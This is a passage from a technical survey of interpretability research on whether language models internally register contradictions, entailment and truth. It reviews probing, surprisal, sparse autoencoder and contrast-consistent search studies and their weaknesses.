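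*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) changes the training instead, multiplying the main classifier's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only classifier. When the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label, the combined prediction is already good, so the main classifier learns little from that example. This helps only with artefacts that the hypothesis-only classifier has learned.

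### Decoding propositions and leaving the comparison to logic

Another approach, which needs no relation labels, would be to read from the hidden states which propositions a text asserts, then use ordinary logic to check whether they are consistent. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did the first step for a small artificial world. Each text described two people and gave each a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. For example, from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

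Decoding the relation first requires recognising the words. Feng and colleagues trained probes on the 40-layer model Tulu-2-13b, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each possible value, such as "nurse", has a direction, which is the average layer-20 hidden state for that value minus the average over all values of the same kind. At every token, the probe chooses the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the hidden state, or none if every product is below a threshold.

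This yields Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but not who does which job. Earlier work had found that the hidden states are roughly sums of two parts:

Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b_name(0), Z(nurse) = f(nurse) + b_job(0)

Z(Laura) = f(Laura) + b_name(1), Z(physicist) = f(physicist) + b_job(1)

Here f depends on the word, and b depends on which of the two people the word belongs to. Matching a job to a name requires finding the directions in which the b vectors lie.

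To find the directions that encode binding, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding in texts about two people and their countries. They moved the binding vectors of the two names to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess which of the two countries each person lived in. Next, they shifted the name states along a direction x and the country states along a direction y. If x and y correspond, the shift restores the binding and raises the probability of the right answer above one half. The second derivative of this probability with respect to x and y is a matrix that shows which directions correspond. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. Finally, the method compares states within this subspace and assigns each attribute to the name it matches best.

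The model appears to use this subspace. In texts about three people, exchanging only these 50 dimensions between two names made the model answer as though the two people had swapped countries.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on new template texts, on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table gives the share of texts for which the probes got all six propositions exactly right, and the share for which the model did when questioned. In the last two columns, the instruction "Always answer the opposite" comes before the text.

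| Text | Probes | Model's answers | Probes, misleading prompt | Model's answers, misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The Jaccard index is less strict than exact matching. It divides the number of propositions that two sets share by the number that occur in either, and the probes scored 0.90 on stories and 0.78 on Spanish. Some of the errors come from word recognition, since the food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts. The binding step is essential, because replacing it with a random 50-dimensional subspace lowered the Jaccard index on templates from 0.99 to 0.33. This is the expected value if half the attributes go to the wrong person, since two sets of six propositions would then share three out of nine distinct propositions.

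The misleading instruction came before the text, so the causal mask allowed it to influence every hidden state the probes read, yet the probes' scores barely changed. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers then had a Jaccard index of 0, while the probes still reached 0.68. In a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased, which suggests that some of the bias affects how the model binds a gender to a person.

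None of this tests whether contradictions can be detected. To find a contradiction between WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Greg, physicist), a program would need a further rule that nobody has two jobs. The probes also can't express "not" or "or", so they couldn't represent "Ann or Bob has the key". With three people in a text, the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third. But if the approach could be extended, it would be able to find inconsistencies among three or more propositions, which a probe for pairs cannot do.

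### Conflicts between a text and the model's memory

A text can also contradict something the model learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. The paper uses "intra-memory conflict" for cases where the training data contained incompatible versions of a fact, and measures these conflicts by how much the meaning of the model's answers varies.

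Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for conflicts between context and memory in Llama 3 8B. They first asked the model questions without a passage, to find out what it remembered, then asked each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the remembered answer. Their main dataset, NQ-Swap, creates contradictions by replacing the right answer in a passage with another name or term of the same type. They trained a linear probe to distinguish supporting from contradicting passages, using the model's hidden state at the last position before the answer.

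In the early layers, the probe was no better than chance. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 and then declined slightly. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before selecting a source, although a difference of two layers is weak evidence for this.

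The 90% may also reflect an artefact like the hypothesis-only one. A swapped name can fit badly with the rest of its passage, so a probe could learn to detect edited passages without relying on what the model remembers. One control would be to make the same swaps in passages about invented people, of whom the model has no memory. A probe that detects conflicts with memory should find no conflicts in these passages.

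Later studies found similar signals in other settings. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained linear probes to detect several types of conflict while models reasoned about images and text, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99. A non-linear probe did not do significantly better. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied these conflicts in code generation. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) sets out a harder test, in which a probe has to recognise a kind of conflict it wasn't trained on. The probe is trained only on NQ-Swap and has to detect conflicts that arise when a model splits a text into single claims. The paper also cites evidence that layers chosen for their accuracy on one dataset can transfer poorly to others.

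### Surprisal and contradiction

The model's output probabilities offer a way to read a relation without training a probe. People rarely contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts text well should give contradictory continuations a low probability. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context C:

surprisal(w | C) = −log P(w | C)

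*Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this correlation with the capital of Malta. Without a premise, "Brasília" has a surprisal of 18.1 as the capital and "Valletta" only 0.16. After the false premise that the capital is Brasília, the surprisal of "Valletta" rises to 2.5, or to 12.8 if the text joins the two sentences with "since" and "therefore".

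Shi and colleagues used this "since … therefore" frame with four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and averaged the surprisal of the hypothesis's content words. Because a token such as "John" can also be the start of "Johnson", they corrected each word's probability for the chance that the word ends there. On SNLI, the average surprisal separated contradictions from other pairs with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70. When contradictions made up their natural share of 31%, the best model's accuracy was about 71%, barely more than the 69% it would get by never predicting a contradiction.

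On three sets of facts from the database Wikidata, the AUC was 0.98 or higher. But in the set about capitals, the models could do well from the hypothesis alone, because the contradictory hypotheses were false statements. Shi and colleagues therefore swapped premise and hypothesis, so that every hypothesis was true and the conflict came from a false premise. Accuracy fell, but much less with the "since … therefore" frame than with the hypothesis alone or with the two sentences placed side by side. This smaller drop is better evidence that surprisal depends on the premise than the near-perfect scores are.

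Surprisal also depends on which words are common and which have just occurred. After "John is not in the kitchen", Llama gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of the places that could complete "John is in the ...", even with the causal frame. It made a similar error after "John is in the bedroom", although it identified that contradiction when asked directly.

### Do an ideal model's probabilities determine entailment?

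Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked what probabilities could reveal in principle. Their ideal model knows exactly how likely every text is. They begin with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks each sentence at random from all those the speaker believes to be true. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by y, then

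x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

A speaker can say x twice whenever x is true, but can say x and then y only when both are true. The two sequences are therefore equally probable only if y is true in every situation where x is.

Suppose John has one, two or three cats, each with probability 1/3, and the only sentences are "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three". The speaker then has as many true sentences to choose from as John has cats. For x = "at least two" and y = "at least one", p(xy) and p(xx) are both (1/4 + 1/9)/3, or about 0.12, so x entails y. p(yx) is also about 0.12, but p(yy) is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9)/3, or about 0.45, so y does not entail x.

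Real speakers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued. Merrill and colleagues model this by making a text more likely the more it tells a listener and less likely the more it costs to produce. For such speakers they derive a different condition, in which $ marks the end of the text:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, adding y tells the listener nothing new, so only the effort of saying it matters. The right side measures this effort by comparing a repetition of y with stopping after y. According to a later erratum, the test can also give a false positive when x and y nearly contradict each other.

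The theorem assumes that the listener takes in everything the first time, so that repetition never helps. It also concerns true probabilities, which a trained model only approximates. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but its training text has few examples from which to learn p(yy), because people seldom say the same sentence twice in a row.

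Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. They took logarithms of both sides and used the difference as a score:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theory, the score should be about zero for entailment and higher otherwise. On four large entailment datasets, the score separated entailment from the rest better than chance, and generally more clearly with better models. But entailed sentences got higher scores than the others, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The pattern was similar when the comparison left out contradictions, so it wasn't only because contradictions are unlikely.

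The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In samples of books, news, reviews and other texts, Merrill and colleagues found that the preceding sentences entailed 0.24% to 1.88% of the sentences that followed. They roughly estimated that this rate would be at most 0.001% if speakers avoided redundancy. Many of the entailed sentences were repetitions, and many others were summaries or conclusions. Assuming that listeners might miss a sentence did not explain the reversal, but assuming that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process might.

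The original direction still worked better for sentences that tested "and" and "or", so someone without labelled examples wouldn't know which way to read the score. A logistic regression that learned the weights of the four log-probabilities from labelled pairs came close to the reversed test on the large datasets. That makes the method a probe with four inputs, which depends on labelled data as other probes do.

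## Does a model's internal state register that a text contradicts itself?

A text can contradict itself within one sentence ("The box is empty and full of books") or across a whole story, as when a character who can't swim at the start swims laps at the end. In both cases, nothing in the text marks which two claims conflict. If a model's hidden states registered the conflict anyway, a probe could check a document for consistency without first splitting it into pairs of sentences.

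### Contradictions and paradoxes in single statements

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Lee wrote five versions of each of 17 philosophical puzzles and contradictions: the original statement, three rewordings, and a control that kept the topic but removed the problem.

Of the 85 statements, 24 are contradictions, such as one about a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Its control is "A square is drawn inside a circle." Another 32 are paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false" or the barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. Lee labels 12 as underdetermined because they raise a conceptual question without contradicting themselves. One example is that a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank. The remaining 17 are the coherent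 controls.

The prompt asked the model to choose one of the four labels, and Lee recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Lee then trained a linear probe at each layer to separate the coherent statements from all the others. All five versions of a puzzle stayed on the same side of each train-test split, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded training example.

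Balanced accuracy was 0.50 on the input vectors, rose to 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. A classifier given only the statement's length scored 0.54, and classifiers given its words or word fragments scored at most 0.52. When Lee shuffled the labels within each family of five, scores as high as 0.79 were very rare, even after a correction for testing 35 depths.

The model's own labels were right for only 47 of the 85 statements (55.3%). It labelled 58 statements as paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. With the three labels other than "coherent" merged into one, its balanced accuracy was 0.67. It caught 63 of the 68 problem statements but accepted only 7 of the 17 controls. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from a better threshold, since the probe learned where to draw the line from labelled examples, while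 the model rejected most statements.

Lee acknowledges a more serious problem. All the coherent statements are controls, and none of the puzzles, original or reworded, is coherent, so the probe may have learned to detect statements that sound like philosophy puzzles. The word classifiers' poor scores don't rule this out, because puzzles about barbers, ships and squares share few words, yet a language model could easily represent all of them as philosophy. The shuffling test doesn't rule it out either, since a probe that detected any consistent difference between puzzles and controls would pass.

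The labels add to the difficulty because they put the 12 underdetermined statements in the same class as the contradictions, even though those 12 could be true. A probe that matched the labels perfectly would be wrong about consistency in those cases.

The remedy is to include coherent statements that sound like puzzles and contradictions that don't. Lee proposes pairs balanced this way, and also small artificial worlds whose rules are in the prompt. Balanced pairs are easier to write in mathematics and programming. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses matched questions in which only one breaks a formal rule, for example by dividing by zero. It separates these from questions whose answer is missing from a passage.

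Lee's stimuli also include no ordinary false statements as a group, so the study can't show whether the model distinguishes false statements from impossible ones. "Paris is in Italy" is false but could have been true, whereas nothing could be a square circle. If the model represents the two differently, a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not also detect contradictions.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied the related distinction between improbable and impossible events, and concluded that models' internal representations reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. They compared the internal states that several models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, produced for commonplace, improbable and impossible events (Brown University, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, 2026). The distinction matters for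 contradictions too, because a model could react to both improbable and impossible sentences merely as unexpected.

### A second model as observer

In practice, most contradictions are between a source and a text based on it, such as a summary that misreports an article. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model, the observer, to find them. The observer reads the source and then the text based on it in one pass, without generating anything. A linear probe takes the observer's hidden state at the final full stop and predicts whether the source supports the last sentence. The observer needs only the text, so the method can be used on writing by any model or person.

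O'Neill and colleagues first tested the probe on 1,000 examples from each of two collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. GPT-4.1 replaced one sentence of each summary with either an accurate sentence or one containing a made-up detail. The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on the first collection and 0.97 on the second, 5 to 8 points above the best of four simpler detectors. Its accuracy fell only slightly when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other. A detector based on shared words dropped from 0.78 to 0.42 when it was moved from CNN/Daily Mail to XSum.

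These news tests are mainly about missing support, because the instructions asked GPT-4.1 for a detail that no one could infer from the article. Such a detail usually doesn't contradict the article.

### Stories that end in a contradiction

To study contradictions, O'Neill and colleagues built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories with endings written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The first sentence of each story gives a fact about a character. The next sentences describe an ordinary day without mentioning that fact, and the last sentence is either consistent with it or contradicts it. In one story, Jack, who has been bald for ten years, goes to the barber shop for either scalp oil or a haircut. In another, Daniel, who can't swim, either watches the swimmers from a bench or swims laps.

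The two endings share most of their vocabulary, so surface methods did badly. Word overlap had an F1 of 0.66, and a check for new names and other entities scored 0.55. Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the source with attention to the continuation, scored 0.48. The probe on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.75, and the one on the larger Gemma-2-27B scored 0.84.

F1 makes these differences look larger than they are. If half the endings are contradictory, a program that flags every ending has an F1 of 0.67, because it finds all the contradictions and half of its flags are correct. None of the three surface methods beat that, and the 9B probe beat it by only 0.08. The 27B model's result is more convincing.

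The paper calls these contradictions purely logical, but of its four published examples, only the one about Daniel comes close to a strict contradiction. In another, the contradictory ending has Sarah eat a peanut butter sandwich despite her peanut allergy, which is dangerous but possible. In a third, Laura doesn't own a smartphone and sends a text, which she could do from an older phone. The probe may therefore respond partly to improbable behaviour, much as surprisal does.

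The probe may also be able to detect a contradiction from the ending alone. Sarah "refused" the sandwich in one version and "ate" it in the other, and a writer who has to avoid a conflict will often have the character decline, watch or wait. A hypothesis-only control, in which the probe reads each ending without its story, would measure this, but O'Neill and colleagues don't report one.

After Gemma-2-9B was trained further on 1,000 stories with correct endings only, a new probe on its hidden states scored 0.89, up from 0.75. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this training helps the model better distinguish supported from unsupported sentences. But the model had also learned how o4-mini writes correct endings, and the probe could have relied on that.

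### Errors that models make on their own

O'Neill and colleagues note that deliberately produced errors may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested observer models on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages in answers from six language models. They averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the tokens of each answer, trained a linear probe on 15,090 answers and tested it on 2,700 others. Across four observers, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. When they asked the same observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the AUC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728.

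LettuceDetect, an ordinary text classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset, had an AUC of 0.864. Averaging its score with the best probe's gave an AUC of 0.924, so the two seem to detect partly different errors. Some of the probe's success could come from cruder cues, at least on question answering, where answer length alone had an AUC of 0.712. On the other two tasks, length was no better than guessing.

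The signal doesn't appear to depend on information available only inside the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the exact token where a hallucinated passage begins. Hidden states from an outside model worked as well as or better than those from the model that generated the text, in some cases even when the outside model was smaller. This is consistent with the useful information coming from reading the text.

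### What happens when researchers push along the direction

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes by having Gemma-2-2B summarise news articles. At the start of each summary, they multiplied the direction by a number α between −60 and 60 and added the result to the hidden state at layer 10. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each summary contained a hallucination.

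At α = +60, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and fewer than 5% were repetitive. At α = −60, 35% contained hallucinations, but 84% were repetitive. The direction clearly affects generation, but changing α doesn't simply adjust accuracy, since pushing towards "faithful" mostly produced repetition. O'Neill and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of the damage any large push would do.

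Repetition appeared again when a probe scored a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Nearly all the passages with the highest faithfulness scores repeated themselves, often word for word, while those with the lowest scores shared no evident pattern.

The first occurrence of a repeated sentence supports the second, so a direction that tracks support should score the repetition as faithful, but a direction that only tracks copying would too. Sentences that copy nearly all of the source's words but reverse its meaning would distinguish the two explanations. The endings in ContraTales are close to this, but the high scores on news came from probes trained on news.

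### Consistent statements that models call inconsistent

Lee's stimuli include self-referential paradoxes, which a model could recognise by their form without working out whether the statements can be true. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) shows that models often make this mistake. For example, this pair of statements sounds like a paradox but is consistent: Ann says "Both of our statements are false" and Ben says "Ann's statement is false." Ann's statement can't be true, because it would then have to be false. So hers is false and Ben's is true, which involves no contradiction.

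Following the references one by one doesn't lead to this answer, because Ann's statement depends on Ben's and Ben's depends on Ann's. One has to try the possible cases. Bae built 56 main families of such circular systems, each with exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" is always the wrong answer. Each system had two comparison versions with the same solution:

- The grounded twin replaces enough references with fixed values to break the loop, so that following the references settles the answer.
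- The constraint twin poses the same logical problem without talking about truth.

Four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for their grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than for the constraint twins. The gap with the grounded twins ranged from 11.6 points for two of the models to 57.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Difficulty can't fully explain these results, because the models did worse on the constraint twins (18% correct) than on the circular systems (32%). Their most common mistake on the constraint twins was calling the answer underdetermined.

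The circular systems also weren't unusual as text, since all four models gave their wording a higher probability per token than that of the grounded twins. Bae concludes that models treat a loop of truth claims as a sign of contradiction. This rule gives the right answer for the liar paradox but the wrong one whenever the loop has a solution. The models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of all circular systems without a solution and 43% of all those with one.

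Bae also made predictions about hidden states and attention. To read a truth value from the hidden state, the study computed a "truth direction" for each layer by subtracting the average state for 64 false arithmetic statements from the average for 64 true ones. At the best layers, this direction separated new true arithmetic statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.977. Bae then measured how far the state at the end of the question lay towards the correct answer.

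| Prediction | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Models call circular systems inconsistent more often than grounded twins | 31.0 points more often | yes |
| The correct truth value is easier to read in grounded twins | 0.31 standard deviations further towards the correct answer | yes |
| Late layers change the hidden state more for circular systems | no significant difference | no |
| Attention patterns at the end of the prompt vary more for circular systems | they vary slightly less | no, the opposite |
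| The correct value is easier to read in constraint twins, as in grounded ones | no significant difference from circular systems | no |

In the grounded twins, the truth direction separated systems whose correct answer was "true" from those whose answer was "false" with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.85, depending on the model. In the circular systems, it was no better than guessing. One possible interpretation is that models say "inconsistent" when they fail to work out the value.

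Two results count against that conclusion. First, the value was just as hard to read in the constraint twins, which rarely drew the answer "inconsistent". Second, when Bae grouped the grounded twins by how many rounds of reference-following they required, the whole advantage came from the 27 families that needed only one. For the 29 families that needed two to four, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, yet the gap in "inconsistent" answers was 31.0 points in both groups.

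The value may exist in another form that a direction fitted to arithmetic doesn't pick up. Models may also work it out later, while writing their reasoning, as Bae suggests. In either case, this direction can't serve as a detector for inconsistency, because a low reading could mean that a system has no solution, that its solution takes several steps to find, or that the direction doesn't suit the task.

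Phantom paradoxes also affect the choice of training labels for a probe. Lee trained a second set of probes to predict whether Gemma would call a statement coherent. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the correct labels, though the 0.92 is uncertain because Gemma called only 12 statements coherent. A probe trained on a model's own judgments also learns its mistakes, so on Bae's circular systems it would probably report contradictions that aren't there.

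### What does a feature labelled "contradiction" establish?

A probe finds only the property that its training labels define. Sparse autoencoders break hidden states into parts without such labels. According to *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state h into a long list of activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state approximately as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

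Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ measures how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is the same for every text. Because only a few features are active at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns or, conceivably, contradictions.

Lee applied a published autoencoder to layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B. The autoencoder splits each state of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active on a typical statement. Lee picked the features that differed most between the four labels. The two chosen for contradiction were active on nearly every statement and differed between labels only in strength. One paradox feature was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on no other statements, but all three could be rewordings of one puzzle. With 16,384 features and only 85 statements, some features will look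 selective by chance, and Lee presents these features only as candidates.

Public catalogues also give each feature a name. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads texts on which the feature is active and describes what they have in common. A second model then tries to predict from that description where the feature will be active in new text.

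Neuronpedia, a website that lists such features, has one from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B that a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labeled "logical contradiction". The feature activates on 0.006% of tokens. The output tokens it promotes most include "Barnard" and "stepwise", and those it suppresses include "convict", "appealed" and "judge". None of these is obviously related to logic, and the entry shows no example texts to check the label against.

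Even an accurate label may fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features. Several features could similarly share the label "logical contradiction" but respond to different things, such as the word "contradiction", arguments about logic, or phrases like "but that can't be right". All of these occur in texts that discuss contradictions without contradicting themselves.

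*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis and separates the claims that the feature predicts a property, that it can steer the output, and that the model uses it to reach a decision. For contradiction, the first claim would require the feature to be active on new contradictions in varied wording and inactive on consistent texts with the same topic and number of negations. Researchers could test the second by adding the feature's direction to the hidden state and checking whether the model starts to report contradictions. The third requires removing the feature while the model judges a real contradiction, and checking that this judgement changes while unrelated ones stay the same. Neither Lee's candidates nor the Neuronpedia label has this support.

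### Could one signal detect every kind of inconsistency?

A general signal for inconsistency would have to be high for any text whose statements can't all be true, and low for every other text, however odd. The experiments measured narrower or different things.

| Study | What the method separates | Consistent texts it may flag |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and open questions | puzzles without a contradiction |
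| O'Neill and colleagues, news | supported sentences from unsupported ones | any new detail compatible with the source |
| O'Neill and colleagues, ContraTales | endings that fit a stated fact from endings that clash with it | unlikely but possible behaviour |
| Bae, models' answers | systems judged inconsistent from the rest | circular statements that have a solution |

Some of these targets conflict. The news probes learn to flag sentences that the source doesn't support. In ContraTales, however, even the correct endings go beyond the story. In one, Jack buys scalp oil, which nothing in the story implies he will do. A perfect detector of missing support would therefore flag both endings of every story and couldn't identify the contradictory one.

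Some evidence suggests that the processing overlaps across the three datasets. O'Neill and colleagues traced the score of a probe at layer 10 back to the components that contributed to it. On both news collections and on ContraTales, the feed-forward steps in layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the one in layer 9 lowered it, while no attention head contributed consistently. But those layers are just below the probe, and a similar pattern of contributions doesn't mean that one probe would classify all three datasets correctly. The paper tests transfer only between the two news collections.

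Bae's classifiers transferred inconsistently between models, even on a single task. Using 15 measurements of hidden states and attention, they could tell a circular system from its grounded twin almost perfectly when trained and tested on the same model. A classifier trained on three models and tested on another had an AUC of 0.98 on Llama 70B, but 0.32 on the smaller Llama model and 0.05 on Gemma, where it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

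A single probe might still work for contradictions that a reader notices at once, such as a square circle or a man who can't swim but swims laps. One could test this directly by training the probe on stories like those in ContraTales and applying it, without retraining, to Lee's contradictions, his underdetermined puzzles and Bae's solvable loops. It should flag only the contradictions. Inconsistencies that take several steps to find are harder to detect, because a model has a fixed number of layers to process a prompt. In Bae's experiments, two rounds of reference-following were enough to make the truth value hard to read.

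## Are the truth values read from a model consistent with one another?

A probe can also score the truth of each statement separately, and we can then use logic to compare the statements. Statements that are all true can't contradict one another, although false statements can also be consistent, such as "Paris is in Italy" and "Oslo is in Spain". This approach requires the scores to be logically consistent. A probe that rates both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true isn't measuring truth, however accurate it is on other statements.

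### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." To choose which hidden states to study, they gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one that placed Chicago in Canada. They then used activation patching, copying hidden states from a second run in which Toronto replaced Chicago, to see which states moved the answer towards TRUE. Patching had a strong effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. The states at the name probably encode only the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for the truth direction at the end of the statement.

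Their method, mass-mean probing, uses the same difference between average true and false states as Bae's later study:

θ = μ_true − μ_false, p(h) = sigmoid(θ·h)

A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements as its direction. It needs no training, and it can find the direction of a feature better than logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. Suppose every state is t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is some other feature that varies independently of truth. The two averages differ by (2, 0), which is the truth direction. Logistic regression can instead find (1, −1), which gives a score of exactly t because f cancels out. That direction classifies the statements better but is a worse guide to how the model represents truth. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, mass-mean probes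 were about as accurate as other probes, and changing the hidden states along the mass-mean directions had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true.

In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, since "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A truth probe that only detected likely text would therefore tend to get the negations wrong.

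Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why predicting text could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions of what came next. A direction learned this way helps the model by indicating what kind of text it is reading, so it need not amount to a belief about the world.

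### Finding the direction without labels

Labels restrict a truth probe to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses logical consistency in place of labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". From the hidden states of each kind it subtracts that kind's average, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe p to minimise

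[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe assigns a low probability to at least one of the two answers.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
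| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the second term, a probe could have no loss by outputting 0.5 for everything, and without the first, it could do so by rejecting every answer. But the first and last rows have the same loss, so CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues took whichever reading was more accurate on the test data, so no probe could score below 50%.

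Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. CCS reached 61.7% on GPT-J, the only purely left-to-right model tested.

### What else satisfies the loss?

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this is wrong. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with the value 1 or 0. A probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the loss

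[1 − h − (1 − h)]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

This is a perfect score for a probe unrelated to the answer. Any feature that flips between the "Yes" text and the "No" text would achieve it. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In the first experiment, they asked Chinchilla-70B about the sentiment of movie reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In the second experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

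In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion about the text being classified, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly predicted the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the second experiment may detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the final answer, rather than represent her opinion. In that case, the probes measure agreement between two parts of the text, which is closer to consistency than to truth or belief.

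The consistency term may also contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried a method that ignores consistency and uses the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" states vary most. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, about one point below that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more individual questions than their accuracies alone would predict.

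One possible fix is to require more consistency, for example across "and" and "or". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because representing what writers believe would help a model predict their text. If a writer's opinions are consistent, they follow the same logical rules as the truth, so adding logical constraints would not separate the two.

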